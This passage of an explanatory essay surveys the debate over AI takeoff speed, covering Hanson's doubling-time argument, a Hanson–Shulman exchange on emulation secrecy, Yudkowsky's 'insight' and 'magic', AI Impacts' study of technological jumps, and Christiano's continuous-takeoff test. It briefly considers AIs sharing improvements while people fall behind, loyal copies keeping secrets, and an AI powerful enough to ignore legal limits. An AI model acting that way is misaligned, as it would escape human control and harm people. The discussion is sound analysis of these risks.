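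The record fits Hanson's trend imperfectly. Farming reached Europe largely with migrants, so many foragers there lost their land to farmers instead of copying them. And although industry spread, the income gap between the richest and poorest countries grew far larger after 1800 than ever before. The trend is clearer in which groups survived than in how much richer the winners became.

Hanson's third reason was that the number of generations per doubling had fallen. With 25 years to a generation, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. But he noted that this argument depends on generations staying the same length. If someone can copy a program in an hour, 720 generations fit into a month.

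A larger problem is that a fixed delay in copying matters more when growth is faster. The table shows how far ahead a leader gets if it grows at the new rate while its rivals wait.

| Doubling time | Delay before rivals copy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 909 years (farming) | 50 years | 4% |
| 15 years (industry) | 50 years | 10 times |
| 1 month (Hanson's forecast, slow end) | 6 months | 64 times |
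| 1 week (Hanson's forecast, fast end) | 6 months | 67 million times |

Hanson's argument avoids this result by assuming that the delay is a fixed share of the doubling time. That assumption may be right if the same fast minds that make discoveries also copy them. But secrecy may not weaken so quickly. A reader of his post pointed out that farming and industrial methods are easy to copy because people can see them, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server.

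### An emulation race

Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about secrecy in an exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. They used Hanson's preferred scenario, in which a company learns to copy a human brain into a computer, making an emulation. Hanson imagined that once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then mostly be making emulations cheaper through many small improvements. It would start selling them as soon as they cost less than human workers, even though this might help rivals copy them.

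Shulman imagined a government or company that scans a few loyal experts and runs millions of copies of them. Because the copies would all start with the same aims, they could cooperate and keep secrets better than any human organization. He noted that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies for years. The Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists supported communism, but it kept them better from Germany.

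Hanson doubted that early emulations would be so loyal, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. He added that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets are never kept. But humans leaked very little to chimpanzees, so a project could leak far more and still stay ahead for six months, which may be long enough at the growth rates he expected.

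As Yudkowsky pointed out, people can't install an AI's better brain design, so Hanson's argument about leakage applies much better to rival projects than to people. If AIs shared improvements with each other, inequality among them could stay moderate while people as a whole fell far behind.

### Insight and magic

In late November 2008, Yudkowsky listed five sources of sudden change in self-improving minds. Three of them, cascades, cycles and recursion, correspond to cases such as human evolution, Fermi's reactor and EURISKO, but insight and magic are harder to connect to a particular event.

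An insight, like general addition in Yudkowsky's parable, saves effort only if it applies to enough problems. Suppose someone faces 1,000 problems that take ten hours each, and spends 500 hours finding a method that cuts each one to an hour. The total falls from 10,000 hours to 1,500. If the method worked on only 20 problems, finding it would have taken more time than it saved. Yudkowsky also gave the example of calculus, which Newton used to understand gravity but which works on many other problems too. Yudkowsky noted that major insights often lead to others but can't be repeated, since nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

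He thought programmers with an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it. Hanson agreed that such insights exist, but guessed that their scope follows something like a power law, with wide insights much rarer than narrow ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 insights, 100 help with at least ten problems, ten with at least 100, and one with at least 1,000. Then the many narrow insights help with about as many problems in total as the few wide ones, and no single discovery dominates. If wide insights were somewhat more common, a few of them would account for most progress. Neither man had data on which is true for AI, although the many small steps in the NanoGPT contest fit Hanson's guess better.

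Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean methods that people haven't thought of yet. He wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines or gigantic engines, and almost none would have mentioned nanotechnology. People in 1900 would have called turning lead into gold impossible, but scientists did it within a century. These surprises all came from other human beings. Just as a gun surprises a wolf, a mind cleverer than ours that was looking for ways to improve itself should surprise us more than other people have.

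This is a good reason to expect that our list of possible shortcuts is incomplete, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because the surprises may include obstacles too. In the 1960s many people expected Moon bases by 2000. They overestimated spaceflight and underestimated computers. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a cleverer mind will find ways around most obstacles, and the limits on experiments and chip factories will test that assumption.

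### Do technologies usually jump?

AI Impacts, a research group, later studied how often technologies improve suddenly. It examined nearly forty trends, including ship size, bridge span and explosive power. It counted a jump as large if one advance equaled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases and 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first atomic bombs and a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than any earlier material. Another was the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. Its designer decided to build it far larger than any earlier ship, and it failed commercially.

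Large jumps happen, but rarely. They may be even rarer than they were in this study, because the researchers partly sought out trends that seemed likely to contain one. The result also depends on what they measured. Atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as any earlier explosive, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. None of the ten large jumps came from a technology that improved itself, so the study can show how often ordinary invention produces a jump but not what self-improvement would add.

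Paul Christiano's 2018 case for a continuous takeoff relies on this ordinary pattern. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it doesn't.

Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary by this definition, since the world economy now takes more than 15 years to double. Hanson's forecast is near the border between slow and fast, because if the economy is doubling every year within three years of the first clear change, there is barely time for a four-year doubling beforehand. He could therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test and still think that no single project would dominate it.

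In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky answered that a smooth line on one graph doesn't rule out a sudden change in what matters. He also doubted that weaker AI systems would raise output much, because laws and slow-moving industries could keep them out of housing or medicine. The economy might then look normal until an AI was powerful enough to ignore those limits, and Christiano's test could indicate a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved steadily.

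Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate, so it was about one bit of evidence for his view. It is weak evidence about takeoff, because a steady trend faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same result.
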